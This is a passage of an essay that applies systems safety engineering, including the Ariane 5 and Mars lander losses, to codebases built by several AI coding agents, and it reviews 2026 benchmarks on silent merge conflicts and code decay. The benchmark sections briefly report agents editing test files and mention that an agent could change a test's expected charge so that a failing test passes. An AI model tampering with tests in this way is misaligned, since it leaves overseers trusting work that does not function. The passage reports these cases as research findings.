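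John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, is more skeptical of the word "emergent". *On Emergent Misbehavior* uses traffic jams as an example. A jam looks emergent if the model of each driver covers only an empty road, but it follows from the model once the model includes fast cars having to brake behind slow ones. Rushby suggests that properties are emergent until somebody learns to explain them. This barely weakens Leveson's thesis, because a tester who examines one part at a time will miss the property whether or not a theorist could explain it.

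Her remedy is to control an emergent property by constraining how the parts behave. The rule about locking accounts in ascending order is one such constraint.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), traced the loss to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

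The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. One routine aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, the engineers kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a crew could restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it, and the board presumed this was because they did not want to change software that worked.

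The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number was too large to convert. The specification required the unit's processor to stop after any such error. A backup unit with the same hardware and software had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

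The developers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal velocity figure, unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible. This reasoning held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5, whose trajectory the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Testers examined the unit rigorously, and for environmental conditions such as vibration or heat they went beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but they never tested it on an Ariane 5 flight path.

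The simulations of complete flights could have exposed the fault, but they used a software model of the unit instead of the unit itself. The engineers had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because it had already passed its own qualification tests. That reason is an example of the trust premise. The board accepted the engineers' reasons as technically valid, including that the test electronics could not match the precision of the real sensors. But it still saw a definite risk in treating a critical part as validated because it had passed tests on its own or had flown on an earlier rocket.

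Leveson counts the loss as an accident without a failed component, since every part met its specified requirements. The board was more critical of the software, in which it found "specification and design errors". It also noted that testing the unit alone with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have revealed the problem. So a per-step check could have caught the fault if the specification had included the trajectory, but more thorough testing against the old specification would not have. In contract terms, the unit assumed a limit on horizontal velocity, nobody recorded that assumption where the new rocket's designers would see it, and the new rocket exceeded the limit.

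### Two spacecraft lost at Mars

Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 as it descended to the planet. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground and trigger the shutdown of the descent engines, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Unfolding the legs during the descent could produce brief false signals. The software stored a false signal and treated it as a landing once it began checking for touchdown. The engines probably stopped about 130 feet above the surface, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*.

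This cause is probable but unconfirmed because the lander sent no data during its descent. The investigating board found compelling evidence for an early shutdown but could not exclude other explanations, such as a micrometeoroid strike on the heat shield or a landing site that was too rough.

Dulac and colleagues say that the legs and the software both performed correctly, since the software engineers had been told that the signals meant a landing. This is a little too favorable to the software, because the designers intended it to ignore any signal that came before the last stage of the descent, and it did not. The spacecraft's requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but the more detailed software requirements did not describe the false signals that made this precaution necessary. A programmer who had only the detailed requirements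 could write software that began using the sensors at the right height but still counted a signal left over from minutes before, and that software would have passed tests based on the same document.

Ten weeks earlier, NASA had lost the lander's companion, Mars Climate Orbiter, to a different kind of fault. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data in English units instead of the specified metric units, according to *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*. The resulting error sent the spacecraft into the atmosphere. The fault appeared at an interface, but one side had clearly broken a written rule. Comparing a single data file with a value worked out by hand in metric units would have made the mismatch obvious. Better per-step checks would have saved the orbiter, whereas at the reactor they would have confirmed again that every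 part followed its instructions.

### How a system of verified parts fails

Rushby asks how a system can fail in operation when its engineers have verified every component and the properties P, Q and R that they required of the design. His first answer is that nobody thought of another property, S, and that trying to verify it would have revealed the fault.

People overlook S partly because stating it may require concepts that do not apply to the individual parts. The designer of a car wants to avoid collisions, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes or the steering. In the payments service, the bank module handles charge requests. The requirement that no customer pay twice for one order cannot be stated in terms of requests alone, because it involves orders. An agent that works only on the bank module therefore has no reason to raise it.

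Rushby's second answer is an unexpected interaction. Suppose engineers have verified that components A and B together provide P, and that A and C together provide Q. When all three run, P can still fail, although each component behaves correctly. For example, a ledger (A) and a refund module (B) may be able to record every refund within a minute. If a program that produces nightly reports (C) takes most of the processor's time from midnight to one o'clock, refunds then wait an hour, even though the report program is correct and its report is on time.

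This is consistent with the rule in logic that a new premise can never destroy a conclusion that already follows. The proof about the ledger and the refund module assumes that they have enough processor time, and adding a third component makes that assumption false. If the engineers had written the assumption down, they would have had to check it again for every new component. Such assumptions explain why adding to even a small running service can break parts that worked before, while the Fermat proof could keep growing without harm to its earlier lemmas.

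Rushby traces all of this to ignorance about what people will require of the whole, everything each part can do, or all the ways the parts can affect one another. Some of his remedies make that ignorance less dangerous. An operating system can give each program a fixed share of processor time and memory, which would protect the refunds from the reports. A monitor can shut down a component that breaks its assumptions. Engineers can remove functions that nobody needs, like the alignment routine that kept running during Ariane 5's flight. None of these remedies stops parts from affecting one another physically, as with the tires and fuel tanks of the airliner Concorde, which Rushby mentions. In the 2000 crash, debris from a burst tire struck the wing and fuel escaped from a tank.

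### Working down from the hazard

The American military learned to look for such faults from a series of missile explosions. In the 1950s, the Air Force made each designer, manager and engineer on its Atlas and Titan missile projects responsible for safety in their own work. Leveson (2003) writes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that many problems at the interfaces went unnoticed until it was too late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of entering service. In one silo, the designers had counterweighted the elevator to raise a fueled missile for launch, but hadn't considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower the missile with the fuel still in it. The mechanism failed in the last five feet of the descent.

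The Air Force responded with system safety, a discipline that starts from the accidents people want to prevent and works down to the parts. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), rests on her view that accidents come from inadequate control, even when no part has failed. Applied to the English reactor, it would go roughly as follows.

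1. The analysts name a loss and the hazards that could lead to it. The loss is a release of chemicals, and one hazard is a reaction without enough cooling. This gives them a constraint: whenever the reactor contains catalyst, the cooling water must reach its full rate.
2. They draw the control structure. The computer commands the catalyst valve and the water valve, sensors report back to the computer, and the computer sends alarms to the operators.
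3. They examine how each command could be unsafe. The computer might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. If the reactor already contains catalyst, it is dangerous to stop increasing the water too soon.
4. They look for reasons why that could happen. The water valve might stick or a sensor might be wrong. Another instruction might also interrupt the increase, and the rule about freezing the controls after a fault does exactly that.

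The analysts could then change the rule so that after a fault the computer first brings the water to its full rate and then holds it there. They would not need to think of the gearbox, because any fault in the plant would have the same effect. An engineer who started by asking what a low oil level in the gearbox could do would have little reason to think about catalyst. The method needs only a description of the design, so a team can use it before anyone writes code. This is a considerable advantage because, by an estimate Leveson cites, 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety are made in the earliest phases of a project.

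STPA still depends on the analysts' list of losses, and they can overlook an S as easily as anyone else. Even a listed hazard can go uncontrolled if somebody accepts a wrong answer about it. Before Mars Polar Lander arrived, more than 50 senior specialists drew up a fault tree, an older technique that starts from a failure and branches back through its possible causes. The tree included a false signal from the touchdown sensors. The contractor's description of the software and its tests satisfied the specialists, but nobody ran the software to check whether the description was true.

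Integration tests, which run several parts together, are the usual way to find such faults, but they can miss some. Investigators found another fault in the lander, unrelated to the crash. If its radio receiver broke during the descent, the software should have switched to a spare after a period without commands from Earth. But the software would switch only if a command had arrived since landing, which was impossible with a broken receiver. Reviewers of the design, code and test plan missed the fault. Several integration tests ran from the descent into the period after landing, but in each one the testers sent commands as soon as the lander was down, which satisfied the faulty condition and hid the fault.

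Budgets and schedules also limit these tests. The lander traveled with two small probes designed to hit the ground at high speed. The project's managers had canceled the impact test of a complete probe to save money and time. Both probes were lost, and investigators never established why. After the Ariane 5 loss, the inquiry board recommended simulating the complete flight before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible.

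The American aviation authority, the FAA, applies the same idea by certifying only complete airplanes and engines, which Rushby attributes to the danger of unexpected interactions. Rushby (2008) explains in *Runtime Certification?* that traditional certification requires the software, the system around it and all the supporting evidence in their final form. This is awkward for software whose final configuration is settled only during installation or operation. Certification also does not guarantee safety. After a DC-10 crashed near Paris because a baggage door failed, an interviewer asked the head of the FAA how he could still consider the door safe. According to an aviation safety pioneer whom Leveson quotes, he answered in earnest that of course it was safe, since the FAA had certified it.

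### Perrow and the case for better parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after Three Mile Island and published it as a book in 1984. He argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its operators do not expect or cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems with both characteristics where an accident would be catastrophic.

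He bases his argument on the complexity that safety measures add. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. Leveson describes a similar case in software, a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one was wrong. All the software problems in its flight tests came from the program that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

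Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two characteristics but reject his pessimism. They object that he considers only one safety measure, redundancy, or duplicating parts, and that many better measures make a system simpler. A plant can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one. A manufacturer can shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them the wrong way round. Designers can also loosen the coupling, as air traffic controllers do when they divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. People can also prepare for an accident without predicting its cause, for example by carrying lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship.

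This is a good reply to the claim that every safety measure makes matters worse, but a weaker one to the claim that some accidents will always remain. Dulac and colleagues partly concede the second claim when they describe the problem as deciding how much risk to accept. Perrow's stronger conclusion is hard to test because, without a measure of complexity and coupling that is independent of the accident record, his supporters can say that any safe system was simpler or more loosely coupled than it looked.

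Reliability engineers object that better parts do reduce accidents, and their best evidence is commercial aviation. Aircraft makers identify hazards, trace them to components, and give each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the FAA's required failure rate. They then meet the targets with sound parts, backups and corrections after every accident. Leveson accepts that this has worked, but attributes the success to strict regulation and slowly changing designs, which let the industry learn from the past. When aircraft makers introduced computer-controlled flight and electronic cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose, and pilots began to make different kinds of errors.

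The aviation method is also partly top-down. The targets for the parts come from an analysis of the whole aircraft, and the regulator certifies the whole aircraft at the end. Its weak point is the assumption that parts fail independently. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off all three oil plugs they had just installed. The two identical units on Ariane 5 also gave no protection, because their failures were not independent.

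Both sides may be right about different stages of a system's development. Suppose a service has 100 serious incidents a year, 80 from faulty parts and 20 from interactions between sound ones. Halving the part failures would prevent 40 incidents, twice as many as eliminating the interaction failures. But if the company improves the parts until they cause only five incidents a year, interactions will cause 80% of those that remain. This could partly explain why Leveson, who studied aerospace accidents after the industry had spent decades working on components, found that most software-related accidents arose from software that did what its engineers intended. Accident reports also leave out the many flights that good components kept safe.

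### What carries over to projects built by AI

The kind of fault that occurred in Ariane 5 can also occur in ordinary software. When an agent reuses a working function from an older product, it inherits that product's assumptions, along with tests written for the old conditions. After the accident, the inquiry board recommended that the project review all the flight software for implicit assumptions about the values it would receive. A company could require the same review for every ticket that reuses code. The simulated unit also resembles a mock, a simple stand-in for another program that developers use to make tests fast, like the simulated bank in the payments example. When the same agent writes a module and a mock of the module it connects to, a misunderstanding about that second module will appear in both, and the test will pass.

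The Mars Polar Lander case may be even more relevant. A group of agents divides a project much as a chain of contractors does, and each ticket is a shortened version of somebody's larger purpose. A ticket that reads "start checking the sensors at 40 meters" omits the reason, which a careful programmer would need. It is easier for a company to give the full specification to every agent than to every contractor, but an agent may not notice the one sentence in it that matters to its own ticket.

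Leveson calls software's lack of physical limits the curse of flexibility. Cost and weight limit how complicated a bridge can be, but a program can easily grow beyond anyone's ability to understand it. Until recently, the labor of writing code also limited how complicated software became. Agents like those that wrote the C compiler have largely removed that limit, so it is now easier to build a system with interactions that nobody has considered.

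Other lessons from aerospace apply poorly to software. Engineers could not take Ariane 5 back 30 seconds after launch, but a software company can release a change to 1% of its customers, watch for double charges and withdraw the change within minutes. It can also run thousands of end-to-end tests, where a space agency might manage one test of a complete probe or none. Perrow's advice not to build such systems is therefore much less persuasive for a payments service than for a reactor, although the company would still have to refund any customers it had charged twice. FAA certification works for aircraft because their designs stay fixed for long periods. If agents added dozens of changes a day to a product, its certificate would be out of date almost immediately unless the company could repeat most of the checks automatically.

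The mix of faults may also differ in AI projects. In the accidents that Leveson studied, experienced teams had already removed most ordinary coding errors, and the remaining faults lay in the requirements and the interactions. Code written by agents might contain many more ordinary errors, and then better per-step checks would prevent more trouble than any analysis of the whole. Accident reports from the 1990s cannot settle this. It requires experiments in which agents write changes that pass their own tests and somebody then runs the changes together.

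## AI-written changes that pass alone and fail together

Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026 to look for semantic conflicts, in which two changes each work alone and merge without a warning but fail together.

Suppose the payments service has a function that charges American cards and takes the amount in dollars. One agent gets a ticket to switch the function to cents, to avoid rounding errors. It rewrites the function, corrects every existing call to it, and updates the tests, which pass. A second agent, starting from the same version of the code, adds monthly subscriptions. Its code calls the function with the number 30, meaning 30 dollars, and its tests pass too. Git, the program most teams use to combine changes, reports a conflict only if the two changes touch the same or neighboring lines. The subscription code is in a new file, so Git merges the changes without a warning,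 and the company charges its subscribers 30 cents instead of 30 dollars.

The compiler reports no error, because 30 is a valid whole number in either unit. A written contract for the function would not have helped, since the second agent's copy still gave the unit as dollars. Neither agent could have found the problem in its own copy of the code.

### Testing the same changes alone and together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a subtler case. One agent speeds up a price list by keeping a copy of each price that somebody looks up, and modifies the existing update function to delete the copy whenever the price changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. If a customer looks up a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100. The first change created a rule,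 which the second agent had never seen, that every update must delete the copy.

To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE. They run one set of tests on change A alone, on change B alone, and on the two merged. If F(A), F(B) and F(AB) are the sets of tests that fail each time, then

interference = the number of tests in F(AB) that are in neither F(A) nor F(B).

Each change alone and the merged code need to be run on the same tests. At first, the researchers ran each change only on its own task's tests but ran the merged code on both tasks' tests, so a change that broke the other task's test on its own looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. After the researchers corrected both problems, nearly all the apparent interference between real tasks disappeared.

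Those tasks came from accepted pull requests to Django, a Python framework for building websites. The researchers found 417 pairs that edited a common file, could start from the same version and merged cleanly. Agents wrote both changes in each pair from scratch, using the task descriptions and without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and in that run a single test failed.

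They got the opposite result when they built the conflicts themselves. They took 12 of Django's helpers (small functions that other code calls) and had a script rename each one, add a required input or change the form of its result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working from the old version, wrote a new function that used the helper. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%), although the new function had passed its own tests. When the model received a short, accurate message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the other runs failed because the model edited the helper itself and caused an ordinary textual conflict.

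The 97% is a poor measure of the model's skill, because an agent can hardly succeed when it has to call a function that somebody else is renaming. It does show that passing tests and a clean merge give almost no protection here. The scripted changes are also relatively easy to catch. In a language with strict types, the compiler would reject a missing function, a missing input or a result of the wrong form before anyone ran a test, but it would accept the 30-cent subscription and the outdated price.

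Xia and colleagues say that their constructed rates do not measure how often such conflicts occur in practice. They suspect that accepted pull requests contain few of them because development and review have already made the changes compatible. That is probably part of the explanation, but the agents wrote their own code, so past reviewers could have influenced only the tasks and the tests. The one failure in 834 runs is therefore some evidence that ordinary pairs of tasks rarely conflict silently. Conflicts that Git reports were much more common. In one representative batch of candidate pairs, about 36% dropped out because the original changes conflicted textually.

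The tests may also have missed some failures, because each pair was checked only with the tests from its two pull requests. In the price example, the second agent would naturally write a test that stores a price, runs the bulk update and checks the new price. This test still passes after the merge because nothing looked up the price before the update, so there is no outdated copy. A test that exposes the fault has to look up the price both before and after the update. An agent that does not know about the copies has no reason to include the first lookup. One in 834 is therefore a minimum, and a better estimate would require records of what parallel agents produce before anyone reviews it.

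### Two agents in one codebase

Two other benchmarks use pairs of agents that both write real code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in which each agent adds a different feature to the same open-source library. The researchers wrote the tests by hand and confirmed that one joint solution could pass all of them. One GPT-5 agent building both features succeeded on 315 tasks, while two GPT-5 agents building one each succeeded on 183. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell from 307 to 168. In an experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

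These scores also count textual conflicts and plain coding errors, so they do not measure silent failures alone. A more informative result is that letting the agents exchange messages reduced textual conflicts, particularly when an agent described its plan at the very start, but GPT-5 pairs succeeded on about 28% of tasks with or without messages. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one failed run, the agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. In 42% of the 50 failed runs the researchers read closely, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as though that work would not exist.

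Those models are from 2025. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested newer ones in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), using tasks from two developers who may not know about each other. In the complementary tasks, the two changes have to share an interface. For example, one agent writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that needs a dictionary, which stores values under labels. In the contradictory tasks, both changes alter the same code in ways that can't be merged mechanically, although a joint solution exists. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 tasks. The table gives the percentage in which the final code met both requirements.

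| How the agents worked | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, but each also has the other's task | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of other models and agent software showed the same drop. In the variant most relevant to the trust premise, each agent could debug its work against the real tests for its own task. Two agents working at once met both contradictory requirements in only 38% of cases, while a single agent with both sets of tests did so in 98%.

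Many of these failures would have been noticed, however. In 58% of the failed contradictory runs, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked, and 98% of those runs produced a conflict that Git reports. A company would lose time resolving these conflicts, but it would not release the code by accident. Failures on the complementary tasks are more dangerous, because in 53% of them the changes merged cleanly but did not match on a name, an input or the form of the data.

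Messages helped little here too, partly because agents sent them early and read them late. About a third of the messages went unread, and recipients read less than a quarter before they started editing. Having the agents work one after the other helped far more and used about as much computing. Mediratta and colleagues object that taking turns is impractical when hundreds of developers share a codebase. But a company could have agents take turns only on tickets that share an interface and run the others in parallel. Identifying those tickets in advance is the hard part, and it requires someone to look beyond any single ticket.

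Neither benchmark estimates how common such conflicts are, because the tasks in both were selected as likely to collide. Mediratta and colleagues say that STALE found interference in most tasks, which is true of the tasks Xia and colleagues constructed but not of those they took from Django's history.

### How much a fuller specification helps

If the agents fail because each lacks information, a more detailed description might be enough to prevent the failures. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, tested this on 51 small Python tasks. Each task was to write a class, which bundles data with the functions that use it. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote every other function without seeing the code that sets up the shared data. To provoke disagreement, Chacón Sartori prompted one copy to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries.

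The combined classes passed 58% of their tests on average when the agents had full descriptions and examples, and 25% when they had only the names and inputs of the functions. A single agent, which could see the setup code and had no instruction about storage, passed 89% and 56% respectively. More detail helped a great deal, but the pair trailed the single agent by about 30 percentage points at every level of detail.

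Chacón Sartori then gave the two incompatible halves to another agent to combine. The agent passed 53% of the tests with the bare description and 89% with the full one, the same as a single agent working from the start. Adding a report of the conflicts between the halves didn't improve the result with the bare description, and lowered it to 82% with the full one. An agent can learn from a conflict report that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which one the class needs.

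Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough for recovery. The experiment supports this only weakly, because an agent with the full specification can ignore both halves and write the class again. Chacón Sartori also argues that the gap does not depend on the artificial preferences, since about 16 points of it remained when both agents could see the setup code. But the agents still had opposite instructions in that test, so it cannot show how they would have behaved without those instructions. The classes are small, and both models tested are from the Claude family.

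In the payments service, a ticket worded "store amounts as whole numbers of cents" will prevent some conflicts that "store the amount" would allow. It can't prevent a conflict when another ticket changes the unit after the agent has started work.

### Testing a helper instead of the user's route

An agent can also break the whole when it works alone with access to everything. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 tasks in which a simulated user keeps adding requests to the same program. After each request, the researchers tested the new work and everything the user had asked for earlier, and the user could report failures up to twice. In 469 of 732 runs (64%), the final program met every requirement. When the researchers rechecked requirements that had passed at an earlier stage, 11% failed. Code quality can also decline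 over many changes in ways that tests do not detect.

Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that ended in failure. In 198 (75%), the agent had not tested the route a user would take or had tested a substitute, such as a helper or a simplified stand-in. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's own test while the live service kept running the old code. In the payments service, an agent might correct the function that calculates refunds and test it thoroughly while the refund button still calls an older copy. The test result would be accurate, but the old code would still calculate customers' refunds.

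Feng and colleagues got the 75% by reviewing only failed runs, so it is unclear how often agents skipped the user's route and still succeeded. If agents skipped it just as often in successful runs, this habit would not explain the failures.

They also found that nine of the 61 tasks were not completed by any model. Of the 108 failures on those nine, 35 (32%) came mainly from inconsistent shared state, meaning that different parts of the program held different versions of the same fact. On tasks that some models completed, only 4 of 155 failures (3%) did. In the payments service, the ledger could mark a payment as refunded while the customer's account page, which keeps its own record, still showed it as paid. An agent can correct and test either part without removing the disagreement.

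This fits the argument that faults between parts are harder than faults within them, but the evidence is limited. Twelve models attempted each task, so all 35 failures could come from as few as three tasks. The reviewers also had no successful run of those tasks for comparison, so their diagnoses are less certain.

### What a joint test set has to contain

Researchers found most of the failures in these experiments by running tests on the combined code. Semantic conflicts are "unverifiable" only in the weak sense that checks on single changes do not cover them. A company that keeps every ticket's tests and reruns them on the merged code before each release will find many of these conflicts. For instance, if one change renames a helper function and another still calls it by the old name, that call fails the first time a test reaches it.

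Whether rerunning the tests exposes the 30-cent subscription depends on how the second agent wrote them. If its test replaces the charging function with a mock and checks that the mock received the number 30, the test will pass after the merge, because the subscription code still sends 30. If the test runs the real charging function and simulates only the bank, it can check that the bank received a request for 30 dollars, and it will fail after the merge. A joint test set should therefore run the company's own code and mock only the external systems.

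It also needs sequences of actions that span tickets, such as looking up a price before and after a bulk update. The expected results should come from what the customer is supposed to get, and the agents being tested should not be allowed to change them. Xia and colleagues discarded all the agents' edits to test files before grading. A company needs a similar rule, because an agent that sees the subscription test fail could make it pass by changing the expected charge from 30 dollars to 30 cents.

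In the benchmarks, whoever wrote the joint tests had information that the coding agents lacked. The engineers behind CooperBench knew every feature that might be combined. Feng and colleagues had a separate author derive the tests from the specification, without access to the model solution. In the shared-codebase study, the researchers wrote 27 of the 155 tasks themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the second requirement and its tests for the other 128, which people then reviewed. So an AI system can write joint tests if it sees both requirements. The researchers also had a reference solution to check the tests against, and they kept a test for a complementary task only if it failed on each half of that solution and passed on the two halves together. A company has no reference solution, so a joint test may be wrong without anyone knowing until it conflicts with the code or with what a customer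 says.

At the payments company, a person or agent who can see more than one ticket must write the tests. One way to arrange this is to keep a separate test suite that the coding agents never see. The author cannot test every combination, since 200 tickets form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and Xia and colleagues point out that a failure may need three or more changes even when every pair works. It is more practical to test a complete purchase, from subscribing to paying to getting a refund, because one such test exercises dozens of tickets together. But it covers only the routes and the order of events that its author thought of. For example, a test in which the customer subscribes, pays and then asks for a refund will miss a fault that appears only if the refund request arrives before the bank has confirmed the payment.

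## Software architecture and what tests do not measure

Suppose the payments company writes every joint test it can think of, and the merged service passes them all. The company then knows that the service does what it should today, but not how much work the next change will take, which depends largely on the architecture.

No test of present behavior can measure this, because two programs that give the same output for every input pass and fail the same tests, however different they are inside. The code for the early ticket stored every amount as a bare number. In another version of the service, an agent first writes a small money module, so that every amount is stored with its currency and other code has to use the module to add, round or print it. While the company sells only in euros, both versions turn a payment of 30 and a refund of 10 into a balance of 20 and print the same receipts.

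The difference appears when the company starts selling in Japan. The yen has no cents, so code that divides every stored amount by 100 gives a customer who paid 3,000 yen a receipt for 30. The daily total also adds yen to euros. With bare numbers, an agent has to find and correct every place that handles an amount. With the money module, it changes little outside the module. If there are 100 such places and each takes 15 minutes, the change takes 25 hours with bare numbers, compared with perhaps one hour with the money module. If the module took two extra hours to write, it was the better choice whenever the chance of selling abroad was above 2/24, or about 8%. That chance depends on the company's plans, so an agent cannot learn it from the code or the tests.

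### Modules that hide decisions

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas explained how to divide a system with such changes in mind. His example was an indexing program that takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. One design had a separate module for each step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing), and all of them worked directly on the same tables in memory. In the other design, each module hid a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module depended on how the lines were stored in memory, and the other modules called it to get a character.

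Parnas then considered possible changes to the program. If the lines no longer fitted in memory, a programmer would have to change every module of the step-by-step design, but only one module of the other. He added that the two designs could produce the same program once assembled. They differed in how people divided the work and in what each person had to know about the other parts. He advised starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them from the others.

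People rarely follow this advice when they write tickets. Tickets usually describe steps that a customer or shop would recognize, such as charging, refunding and paying out, and each of those steps has to handle amounts of money. No customer asks for a money module, so it is unlikely to get its own ticket.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the most important quality of a design is conceptual integrity, meaning that the whole system reflects one set of ideas. He would rather leave out a good feature than include many good features that do not fit together. In the payments service, a refund could be a negative payment, a record of its own or a change in the original payment's status. Any of these works. If three agents each choose a different one, their tests will pass, but the monthly sales report and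 every later ticket about refunds will have to handle all three.

Brooks's remedy was to have one person, or a few who agree, design the system while others build it. He also wanted every programmer to see all of the project's documents, but in the 1995 edition he conceded that Parnas had been right to shield programmers from the details of other people's modules. Parnas's approach suits agents, which usually see one ticket and part of the code, but somebody still has to choose the modules.

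*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) summarizes work by Konrad and colleagues, who found that coding agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such. Changing only the wording of a prompt produced systems with different structures for the same task. The wording of a company's third ticket may therefore have accidentally determined whether its code represents money as bare numbers or uses a money module.

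### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents cope with their own designs, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new requirement and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior. The agent chooses the structure and never sees the tests.

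One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout will have to rewrite much of the code at the second checkpoint and probably again at the last.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict score, which requires passing every test for the checkpoint and all earlier ones. This score is harsh because an early mistake fails every later checkpoint until the agent happens to repair it. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when the researchers ignored tests from earlier checkpoints, and 66.8% when they counted only the behavior the requirements explicitly described.

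Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their main measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop typically adds 1. With SLOC for the number of lines of code,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

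erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

Suppose the payments service has three functions. Charging has a CC of 8 and 64 lines, so its mass is 8 × √64 = 64. Refunding has a CC of 4 and 25 lines, so its mass is 20. Paying out has a CC of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 16. Erosion is the share of mass in functions with a CC above 10, so it is 0. After a few more tickets, the agents have added discounts, retries and currency rules to the charging function, which now has a CC of 14 and 100 lines. Its mass is 140 and the total is 176, so erosion is 140/176, or about 0.80. If the agents had put the additions into two new functions with a CC of 4 each, erosion would still be 0 and the same tests would pass.

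Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, the function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, although one shared helper would have been enough. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs.

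Ordinary tests do not detect this kind of decline. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), another benchmark, scores the structure of code separately from whether it works. In 85% to 98% of the cases where code from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 got worse, only its structure declined, and it still ran correctly. With the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, both scores fell together in 64% of cases.

### Human code and newer models

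Human programmers also let code decay, so Orlanski and colleagues computed the same measures for 473 open-source Python projects, using 13,667 versions from their histories. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Projects with over 10,000 GitHub stars had only slightly more erosion than hobby projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human histories.

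The agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step, but that comparison is less convincing. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a large feature to a small new program, while a human project's step is the gap between two versions sampled from a history that may span decades. The human projects also had users and reviewers, who would probably have objected to a 240-line function.

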